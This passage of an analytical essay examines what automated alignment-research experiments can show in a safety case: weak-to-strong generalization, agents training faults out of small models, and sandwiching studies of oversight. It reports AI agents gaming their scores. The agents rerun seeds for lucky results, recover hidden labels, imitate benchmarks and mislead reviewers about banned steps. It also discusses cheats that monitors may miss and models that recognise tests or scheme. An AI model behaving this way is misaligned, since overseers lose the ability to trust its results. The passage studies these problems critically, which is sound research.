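- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training), kept the model with the luckiest score, and used it to train the next one.
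- Some agents used changes in the score to recover a few of the hidden test labels.

None of the authors had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the hacks do not invalidate the results because the researchers detected and disqualified the entries. That may well be right for the hacks they found, but a safety case would also need some evidence about any they missed, for example from planting known cheats among the submissions.

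Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could ask for a score prevented hacking only when the limit was very severe, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any limit that left the agents able to do useful work, they planned their submissions more carefully and the same hacks came back. This makes sense for the shortcuts in particular, because an agent can see from the problems themselves that one answer is more common and then needs only one submission to benefit from it.

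A team at Arcadia Impact, which runs similar loops, had the same trouble. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, it describes runs in which four to six Claude agents submitted work to a leaderboard for about 16 hours. One agent decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. In another run, where a language model graded a blog post, all the agents eventually did this. A reader replied that he had limited Claude to 20 submissions and told it that only a separate, hidden test counted, but it still used the last 13 on the same algorithm with different random seeds.

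In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the top score immediately, which made the score useless, so they devised harder tests of their own and used those to improve their methods. The team thinks the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their score. The team repeated the run with one fewer agent and got roughly the same behaviour. This is only one task, but it suggests that the problem comes partly from rewarding the agents for a higher score, which a submission limit does not change.

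### "The method scores well on this dataset"

This is the claim the experiment supports best. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the improvement is large and the best method also did well on maths, which its inventor had not been working on.

The agents could optimise against the test score, so the 0.97 is still not strictly a held-out result. Wen and colleagues call the test set essentially a validation set, the kind of data researchers use to choose between versions of a method. The score on new chat data would therefore probably be somewhat lower. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks until the end.

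Someone writing a safety case could fix this with fairly little work by freezing the method, training with it several times using new random seeds, and scoring it once on chat data that no agent had touched. The resulting claim would be narrow, covering only that task with those two models, but other people could check it.

### "It works by using what the strong model knows"

A good score does not establish this second claim, because the shortcuts on maths and code also produced good scores. Agents working directly on those two tasks found many ways to do well without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge, so Wen and colleagues kept the tasks out of the main search.

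On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on out-of-distribution test questions, which differed from the training questions. If the most common answer is usually right in both sets, a method that always chooses it will do well on both. A safety case therefore cannot treat success on an out-of-distribution test as proof that a method avoids shortcuts.

The claim is better supported for EM Posterior, because anyone can read how the method works. It takes the student model's predictions as an input, and it stopped helping when those predictions became weak. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. But they expect that optimising only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and in Arcadia Impact's runs the agents' descriptions of their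 work became harder to follow over time.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove in a simplified mathematical model that a student can surpass its teacher if pre-training has given it a good enough starting point. The student improves at first and then stops at a level set by the teacher's bias. Real language models are much more complicated, so the proof gives some theoretical reason to expect this mechanism but doesn't show that a particular method uses it.

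Direct experiments would be more convincing. A developer could replace the student with a model of the same size that had no pre-training. If the score barely changed, the method would not depend on the student's knowledge. The developer could also scramble the teacher's labels. If the score barely changed then, the student might be doing well without any supervision, which is useful on a benchmark but not much help in controlling what the student learns.

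### "It transfers to a production model"

The result of the only direct test of this claim was indistinguishable from no improvement. This does not rule out transfer, but a safety case needs positive evidence of it, and there is none yet. The successes on maths and code do not provide that evidence, because they used the same two small models.

Wen and colleagues report that ideas that depend on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in a prompt mostly failed on the small models, which were not capable enough, but might work on larger ones. The search may therefore have discarded the methods that a company would most want for its production models, and kept others that depend on features of small ones. They recommend letting agents work with several datasets at once and testing the agents' methods on new ones. Searching on larger models would address the problem of scale more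 directly, but each experiment would require more compute.

Even a clear improvement on Sonnet 4 would have been evidence only about helpfulness. A company that wanted to use the method to reduce deception would have to show separately that it worked for that purpose, because the teacher might make different kinds of mistakes about deception.

### "It would let people supervise a more capable AI"

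The set-up exists to support this claim, but the experiment provides the least evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues break the argument that training on a proxy generalises into three claims: success on the proxy indicates success on the real task, that link survives the move from training to deployment, and the performance does too. They are most worried about the first. The tests on maths, code and Sonnet 4 all applied the method in new settings and measured the proxy again. None tested whether a good PGR indicates success at the real task, which is people supervising an AI whose work they cannot check.

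Burns and colleagues identified two differences between current experiments and the supervision of future superhuman models that could make weak-to-strong results look too good. First, a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it may easily learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes. Today's strong models have had much less practice at imitating weak ones. Second, the training data of today's strong models includes examples of people doing tasks similar to those in the experiments. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out because nobody has written it down.

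EM Posterior has a further problem that neither difference covers. Where the teacher is unreliable, the method trains the student on the student's own initial answers. This is sensible for a small model with no reason to mislead anyone, but a scheming model could choose its answers to produce the training labels it wanted. The method would be most likely to accept those answers on the questions its supervisors knew least about. A safety case that relied on EM Posterior would first have to show that the model answers honestly before training, which may be close to what the method was supposed to achieve.

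Parts of the claim can be tested experimentally. Burns and his co-authors suggest having children of about nine supervise the strongest current models, to see whether human mistakes have the same effect as a weak model's. They also propose using a student trained on weak labels as the judge in further training, to see whether its judgement stays reliable when another model optimises against it. They do not think strong benchmark results would ever be enough on their own, and want a thorough understanding of when and why a method works.

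Anthropic suggests in its summary that a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains could train automated researchers to judge work that has no clear score, such as an agent's plan for a research project. If the method only appeared to work, the researchers trained with it might approve other faulty methods.

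## Anthropic's automated alignment training, August 2026

Four months after the weak-to-strong experiment, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents train known faults out of existing models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built more checks into the agents' research loop, and each check can support a particular claim in a safety case. They also report enough about the checks to show where those claims are weak. A revised version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

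### How the loop works

Chen and his co-authors ran the loop separately for each of ten faults. The target models were small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and for each fault the researchers picked a model with plenty of room to improve. Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

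1. Read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, search the web and choose an idea.
2. Write a short paper on the method, with its training objective, its data and at least five references.
3. Submit the paper and the code to automated reviewers.
4. Train the target model, using one GPU for about 30 minutes.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, then share the scores and code with the other agents.

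For each fault, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores but did not get the test questions. The researchers held out one more benchmark for testing.

| Fault | Target model | Gap closed by the best method | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
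| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | A new kind of incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | A data-protection law left out of the other tests |
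| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Unseen games from one of the same benchmarks |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | False premises, with pushback over several turns |

In all ten cases, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the original model on the held-out test.

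The researchers required each held-out test to cover the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were optimising, but in different circumstances. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and tested only lying under pressure. A safety case could therefore claim that the winning method reduces lying under pressure, but would need other evidence about deception in general, especially scheming.

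### Why the score is a geometric mean

The percentages in the table come from a formula much like the one for PGR. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method has closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If a model resists 40% of jailbreaks before training and 88% afterwards, the method has closed (0.88 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60 = 0.8 of the gap. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean across benchmarks, multiplying the n results together and taking the nth root. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If it closes none of the gap on the third benchmark, or makes the model worse there, its score is zero.

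Chen and colleagues chose this formula so that an agent could not offset neglect of one benchmark by doing very well on another. The formula supports the claim that a method changes the model's behaviour in general, because a trick that works on only one dataset scores zero.

The researchers also tested what happens when agents optimise for a single benchmark. On prompt injection, the resulting method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third, where the model became easier to attack. The agents had optimised for neither of these. The method still closed 69% of the gap on the usual held-out test, so anyone who looked only at that test would have accepted it.

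The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each optimising for a different benchmark. All three teams improved their own score, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on benchmarks the teams had not optimised for. A safety case should therefore include several tests that the method was not optimised for and report the worst result.

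Like PGR, the score is relative. If a model lied in 60% of test cases, closing 82% of the gap would still leave it lying in about 11%.

### Evidence that the method earned its score

The agents' short papers support the claim that people know what the winning method is and why the agent that invented it expected it to work. The agent writes the paper before training, and the system then locks the text so nobody can change the explanation to fit the result. An automated reviewer compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially or the paper omits something a reader would need to reproduce the method.

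The winning method for deception shows that such a paper can contribute a testable explanation of why a method works. The method trains the model on pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model learns to correct the false statement and accept the true one. The agent argued that because only the truth of the statement differs, the model has to learn to respond to truth and cannot succeed by contradicting everything. The explanation is clear, but a good score does not confirm it. A developer could test it by training a model without the true statements and checking whether it starts to contradict true statements.

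Explanations like this may get harder to check as a run goes on, because the methods became more complex over time for every fault. The extra complexity may not have helped. Later methods scored higher overall, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. A safety case for a simpler method would be easier to write, so a company could reasonably choose one that scores almost as well as the winner.

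Another reviewer, running on Claude Opus 4.8, supports the claim that the improvement did not come from test data or from copying a stronger model. It reads the actual code and forbids both. Its approval applies only to that exact code, so an agent that edits the program must resubmit it. But the reviewer and the agents are the same model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights and training data may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than those of different people, so this reviewer may overlook the same problems as the agent that wrote the code.

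The held-out questions belong to a separate user account that the agents have no permission to read, and the evaluator returns only overall scores, so keeping the test data isolated does not depend on an AI's judgement. This is good evidence that the agents did not copy the held-out questions, but they could still know how the public benchmarks work. One agent wrote in its reasoning that planting a false belief in a prompt is "exactly what the sycophancy_eval does", and planned to disguise its training data as something more general.

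### The 39 methods flagged for cheating

After each run, other models read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed any that looked suspicious. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewers about a banned step. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

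No flagged method became a winner. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but the company adds that future models might not. Chen and his co-authors also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

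Even if only 1% of methods contained a cheat that the monitor missed, a run of 150 methods would have a 78% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). Because the search selects the highest-scoring method and a successful cheat raises a method's score, cheats could be much more common among the winners than among all attempts. Although 1,601 programs are too many for people to inspect, a company can have them inspect the ten winners.

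### The open-ended audit

The most independent test of the winning methods used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. The agents in the main experiment did not optimise against Petri, and the researchers did not use it to choose the winners. In Petri, one AI model creates scenarios that might lead the target model to misbehave and talks to it for up to five turns. A judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles.

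The trained models did better than the originals for almost every fault and length of conversation. This supports the claim that the improvement extends beyond the format of the benchmarks, but the size of the improvement varies a lot. For prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closed about 86% of the gap to a perfect 1, close to the 79% closed on the benchmarks. For deception, the rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, which closed about 28% of the gap, although the same method had closed 82% on the benchmarks.

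The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Petri's judge rates the worst moment of a whole conversation. Still, a rating of 5.7 is far from safe. I expect a reviewer assessing deception to give the audit much more weight than the benchmark score.

Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for these two faults. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard was rated 5.4, within the margin of error of the winner's rating. A method near the bottom, with a slightly positive benchmark score, made the model worse than before training, with a rating of 8.1. The researchers suggest several reasons why audit ratings stop improving near the top of the leaderboard. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, such small models may be unable to get much safer, or the gains may continue too slowly to detect with four methods per fault. They did not run the experiments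 that would distinguish these explanations.

### The luck of the best of 150

Each winner is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that this inflates its score. If all 150 were equally good, the winner's score would on average exceed its true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise, or about 8 points if the standard deviation is 3 points.

Noise of 3 points is realistic. The benchmarks average about 200 questions, and a model that gets 80% of 200 questions right has a standard error of 2.8 points. If it started at 50%, it could gain at most 50 points, so the error in the gap closed doubles to 5.7 points. Averaging over four benchmarks reduces this to about 2.8.

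In practice the methods differ in quality, which makes the problem smaller. If the standard deviation of their true quality were 10 points, luck would add only about 2 points to the winning score, because the winner would usually be a good method. The 8-point figure is more relevant late in a run, when agents submit many versions of the same leading idea. An 8-point error would hardly change the conclusion about reward hacking, at 96%, but it would be nearly a third of the 26% for sycophancy.

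A fresh test removes this error as long as nobody uses it to choose the method. The leaderboards ranked methods without the held-out test, so the top method's held-out result on each is unbiased. For the audit and the larger models, however, the researchers chose the leading method with the best held-out score. With three candidates and 3 points of noise, luck would raise the chosen method's held-out score by about 2.5 points. The researchers did not use Petri to choose the method, so its ratings also avoid this bias.

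Fresh tests do not remove a flaw that all the tests share. For example, a model that refuses nearly everything looks safe on any jailbreak benchmark, including a fresh one. In the runs with a single jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, one of the benchmarks, while methods that passed closed 29%. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

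A fresh test is also too small to rule out rare faults. If a model passes all 200 independent test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Many safety cases would need to rule out far lower rates.

### The capability check

A company also needs to know that training has not damaged the model. The evaluator gave each trained model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 prompts with exact instructions to follow. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the original model's.

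Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the maths score by 10 points. These methods passed because the check detects only drops above roughly 11 to 13 points. For example, a score of 70% on 200 prompts has a margin of error of about 6.4 points in each direction, so it must fall by nearly 13 points before the two intervals separate.

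Noise could explain any one of the drops, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. The ten faults share only five target models, so the comparisons are not independent. If a model's original score and the n scores compared with it differed only by noise, the original would be the highest one time in n + 1. Multiplying these chances across the five models gives a chance of about 1 in 200 that all ten scores would fall from noise alone.

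Anthropic nevertheless claims in its summary that the agents improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The revised paper makes the weaker claim that the methods "largely" preserve capability. The evidence supports only the still weaker claim that no method caused a collapse on these three tests. A smaller loss of capability could matter for safety as well as usefulness, since a model that follows instructions less exactly may also be worse at following safety instructions.

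The check treats a method as harmless unless there is clear evidence of harm. A safety case has to start from the opposite assumption. The developer would state the largest acceptable loss, say 3 points, and show that the real loss is smaller. Measuring the difference to within 3 points either way would take about 1,800 prompts per model instead of 200, if the model gets about 70% right. That is a lot to run for every attempt, but a developer only needs to do it for the method it intends to use.

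### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 human researchers, all of whom had published on at least one of the ten faults, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. This is a serious handicap because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. An agent that sees the zero can fix the problem in its next attempt. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

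The headline figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people, exaggerate the difference further because the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. Both methods had the same core idea, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly.

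These results support using agents to search for methods. They add little to a safety case for a method, though it may be somewhat reassuring that a human expert independently thought of something similar.

### Larger models and a checkpoint of Opus 4.8

The researchers used each winning method to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original targets, and the gains on the held-out tests persisted. Some of these models came from a different developer, which makes it less likely that a method depends on the quirks of one model family. But the largest had 14 billion parameters, so a claim about frontier models would still be a big extrapolation.

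In other runs, agents searched directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters for a week. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, as measured by Petri. Improving one behaviour can make another worse, which the main experiment would not have detected. The researchers also added checks for ways a model could get a better rating without becoming safer. It might produce nonsense that the judge rates as harmless, recognise that it is being tested, or refuse too many harmless requests.

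Each of these is a defeater for the claim that a better audit score means a safer model, and refusal was the most important. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 22%. Another scored 48% but failed because it refused too much. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winning method passed the refusal check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Such a narrow pass would be expected from a long search against a fixed limit, so a safety case should include a new measurement of the winning method's refusals on fresh conversations.

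The test closest to a company's real use was on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This production result is much better than April's. In April, however, the researchers applied a method found on small models to Sonnet 4, whereas here the agent searched on the Opus checkpoint itself. The new result therefore supports searching on the model the company wants to train, but it is not evidence that a method found on a small model will work on a large one.

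The audit was also the target of the search this time, so it is no longer a fresh test, and some of the 65% may be luck. To check for test recognition, the judge looks for signs in the conversation that the model knows it is being tested, so a model that noticed but gave no sign would pass.

The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison is generous, because the checkpoint had already received some alignment-relevant training and the audit covered only ten faults. Chen and his co-authors say the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

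Until someone tests whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning, a safety case would have to require the company either to apply the method last in training or to repeat the safety tests after any later training.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The researchers argue that this kind of work is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks measure whether a fix works. The original paper contrasted "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human". The revised version refers to benchmarks or evaluations that people specify in advance, which is more accurate because people still have to decide what to measure.

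They cannot do this for faults that nobody has noticed yet or that seemed too minor in earlier models to measure. Other faults may appear only when an agent works for days. Each test would then take too long to try hundreds of methods, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capability. They propose training models to forecast which new faults are likely and which experiments are worth running, but those forecasts would also need supporting evidence.

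The benchmarks depend on human judgement even for familiar faults. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the questions brought out the intended behaviour. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no wrong labels almost half the time (0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47).

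## Sandwiching: showing that an evaluation measures what it claims

Reading 25 answers by hand is a reasonable way to check a jailbreak benchmark, because most people can see whether a model has agreed to a harmful request. This check is much less useful when the readers can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model and experts mark how well they did, so researchers can study this problem while experts can still judge the answers. In a safety case, sandwiching could support the claim that an evaluation based on human judgement measures what its designers say it does.

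### From a proposal to an experiment

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported the first experiment based on her proposal in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They explain the idea with her example of medical advice. A language model has taken in far more medical research than any doctor, along with a lot that is outdated or wrong. In the example, people with no medical training try to get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. Doctors take part only at the end, when they judge the advice.

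The doctors don't help because nobody could provide that help for a system that surpasses every doctor. Bowman and colleagues therefore want methods that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, before any expert gives them feedback.

In their experiment, the model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, and the non-experts answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The only oversight method was conversation, in which participants could question the assistant however they liked.

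| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants working individually with the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues concluded that researchers could usefully study scalable oversight with the models of the time, but not that conversation would be good enough for more capable systems. Even the voting groups' most confident answers were right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

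The experiment also departed from the proposal in ways that matter for a safety case. No experts took part, and the MMLU figure is an estimate of how well a committee of experts would do. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Supervisors of a superhuman system would not get this feedback. The researchers also excluded one participant per task who, without help, had scored far above the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). This was reasonable because the non-experts must be less capable than the model, but it made it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

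### What later experiments found

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that people were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the assistant. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole result. Suppose participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, which would give them the 57% they scored alone. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 75% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57). They did score about 75% with the model, so they could have reached that score without noticing any of its mistakes. The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, below the observed 77%, and Recchia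 and colleagues agree that this strategy does not explain the QuALITY result.

They then ran two experiments with two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first, 192 people talked to a model whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. The participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting those answers. Reading arguments for both options beforehand did not improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

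In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They got 74% right, or 73% if the model also suggested what to look up. Ten people who did the research without any AI got 73%. The research made participants, including those who earned $15 for each correct answer, more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong.

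Results with debate are somewhat better for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy did not improve under consultancy, where a single copy argued for one answer.

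Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as transfer, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test (p = 1.0).

Language models were less consistent judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. An automated research loop could test protocols much faster on model judges than on people, but a developer who planned to use human judges would still have to repeat the test with people.

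Researchers have also used sandwiching on open-ended tasks, not just multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people who may lack software expertise try to get a model to produce what they have in mind. An expert who took no part then judges how closely the result matches their intent. This is closer to supervising an automated researcher, whose work is also open-ended.

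### The inference a safety case would need

Written out, the argument from a sandwiching experiment to a more capable system looks like this:

1. The model could do things that the non-experts could not.
2. With the oversight method, the non-experts judged its work about as well as experts did.
3. Therefore, with the same method, experts will be able to judge the work of a system that surpasses them.

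The published experiments do not fully establish the second line, because the assisted participants in 2022 still fell well short of the expert estimates. Even if a new method established it, the conclusion would depend on four further assumptions.

### The gap is of the same kind

On MMLU the non-experts lacked textbook knowledge, and on QuALITY they lacked time, but experts supervising a superhuman system may lack concepts no person has ever had. Bowman and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so their model had already received some training for the task.

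A developer could support this assumption by showing that the method works for several kinds of gap and keeps working as the gap widens. For example, school pupils, undergraduates and physics graduates could use it to judge the same physics solutions. If all three groups were equally accurate, the method would seem to supply what the judges lacked. If the pupils remained far behind, the method would depend on what the judges already knew.

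A success rate that falls as the gap widens would defeat the assumption. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and others on four oversight games, in which every protocol succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Recchia and colleagues' explanation of the MMLU result would also defeat it, because people can't fill gaps in the knowledge of a system that knows everything they know.

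### The model is not trying to mislead

The assistant in 2022 made many mistakes, but nobody had trained it to deceive the participants. Recchia and colleagues studied 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together by probing the model in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. A model that was good at deceiving people would avoid contradicting itself and would not support the right answer by accident.

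Judges do worse when the adviser works against them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which an adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate in this setup than with debate. When the adviser was a person, many of the errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

The best support would therefore be a sandwiching experiment with a model trained to persuade judges of wrong answers. Telling an ordinary model to defend the wrong side is a weaker test because, as Recchia and colleagues note, a model trained to be truthful may do it badly.

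Even a good result against a trained deceiver would not rule out a scheming model that is honest only where experts can check its answers. The safety case would need either separate evidence against scheming, such as readings of the model's internal activity, or a control argument.

### The judges' errors are not systematic

Three people who are each right 75% of the time on two-option questions would be right 84% of the time by majority vote if their mistakes were independent. Voting raised accuracy from 77% to 86% on QuALITY, but by less than three points on MMLU. Perhaps the MMLU participants often made the same mistakes, for example by believing the same false claims from the assistant. The evidence for this is weak because there were only 100 questions.

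The confirmation bias in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment is stronger evidence of systematic error. They warn that this bias could also affect people who only guess what the model would say. Someone assessing whether a model is aligned may expect the answer to be yes because the model is so good at other tasks, and interpret the evidence to fit that expectation.

Discussion among judges may make this worse. Carro and colleagues found that, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so a developer could reasonably require judges with different backgrounds.

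The developer needs error rates for each kind of question, as well as an overall average, to support the assumption. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The assumption would fail if most judges were wrong on some type of question and stayed wrong with more time and more colleagues. A capable model could steer its arguments towards those questions.

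### The expert answers are right

This is easy to accept for exam questions but much harder to accept for research. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. If each pair had one better report and the experts made independent mistakes, 58% agreement would mean each expert was right about 70% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A perfect judge would then agree with an individual expert about 70% of the time.

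Using several experts per question would help; with five, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. But agreement is good evidence only if the experts could have disagreed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists widely believed light travelled. Non-experts in a sandwiching experiment in 1880 would have lost marks for doubting it.

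Independent evidence of the right answer, such as a later experiment or a mathematical proof, would therefore support this assumption better than a larger panel. Finding that the experts share an untested theory would be a reason to doubt the assumption. This is a serious possibility in alignment research, because nobody has yet been able to check the experts' judgements about superhuman systems against how such a system behaves.

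### When the model surpasses the experts

Once the model surpasses the experts who mark the results, a disagreement between the experts and the assisted judges may mean either that the judges made a mistake or that the method helped them see something the experts missed.

Suppose the experts are right on 90% of two-option questions and the assisted judges on 98%, with independent mistakes. The two groups will agree about 88% of the time. Judges who copied the experts would agree with them 100% of the time but be right on only 90% of questions. A research loop that optimised for agreement with experts would therefore choose the less accurate method.

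The developer could still compare assisted experts with assisted non-experts. If both groups reached the same answers, that would suggest the experts' extra knowledge no longer mattered, as it should with a scalable method. But the groups would also agree if the model had misled them in the same way.

Otherwise the developer has to rely on the method's earlier record. Suppose the method worked on the first attempt in each of ten subjects where experts could still check the results. Even if those subjects were a random sample, the method could fail in up to 26% of similar subjects, at 95% confidence. A subject that no expert has mastered may not be similar. The safety case should therefore name the most capable model whose work experts could still check, and treat claims about more capable models as extrapolation.

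### Two substitutes for a superhuman task

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on research tasks that have no clear marking criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. To study oversight of such tasks, researchers need substitute tasks with known answers, and Bowkis and colleagues proposed two in 2026.

One approach is to use tasks that only non-experts find hard to supervise. This applies sandwiching to research judgements, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Domain experts provide the answers, and researchers measure how much each oversight method helps non-experts. These experiments can begin now in any field with reliable experts. However, they depend on all four assumptions, and the last is especially doubtful because experts disagree about research judgements.

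The other is to use finished research that postdates the model's training data. The researchers know the result, but the model can't have memorised it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts solve these research problems with help from AI agents, or giving agents the notes and code from a partly completed project and seeing how well they continue it. More finished research would be available for testing older models, because their training data ends earlier.

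Later events supply the correct answer here, so experts can also be the judges. A physicist who has not seen an experiment's result is in roughly the same position as a future supervisor, who must assess a prediction before anyone knows whether it is true. Finished research is therefore a better stand-in for the situation a safety case has to cover.

However, it has practical problems. An agent with web access may find the published result. Projects that ended in a publication may also be easier to judge than those that failed, and a recent finding may turn out to be wrong. More problems are available for older models, but these models are less capable, so the developer would have to argue that the findings apply to newer ones. People completed all this research, so it cannot show what happens with work that people could not have done.

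### A protocol that raises accuracy from 60% to 80%

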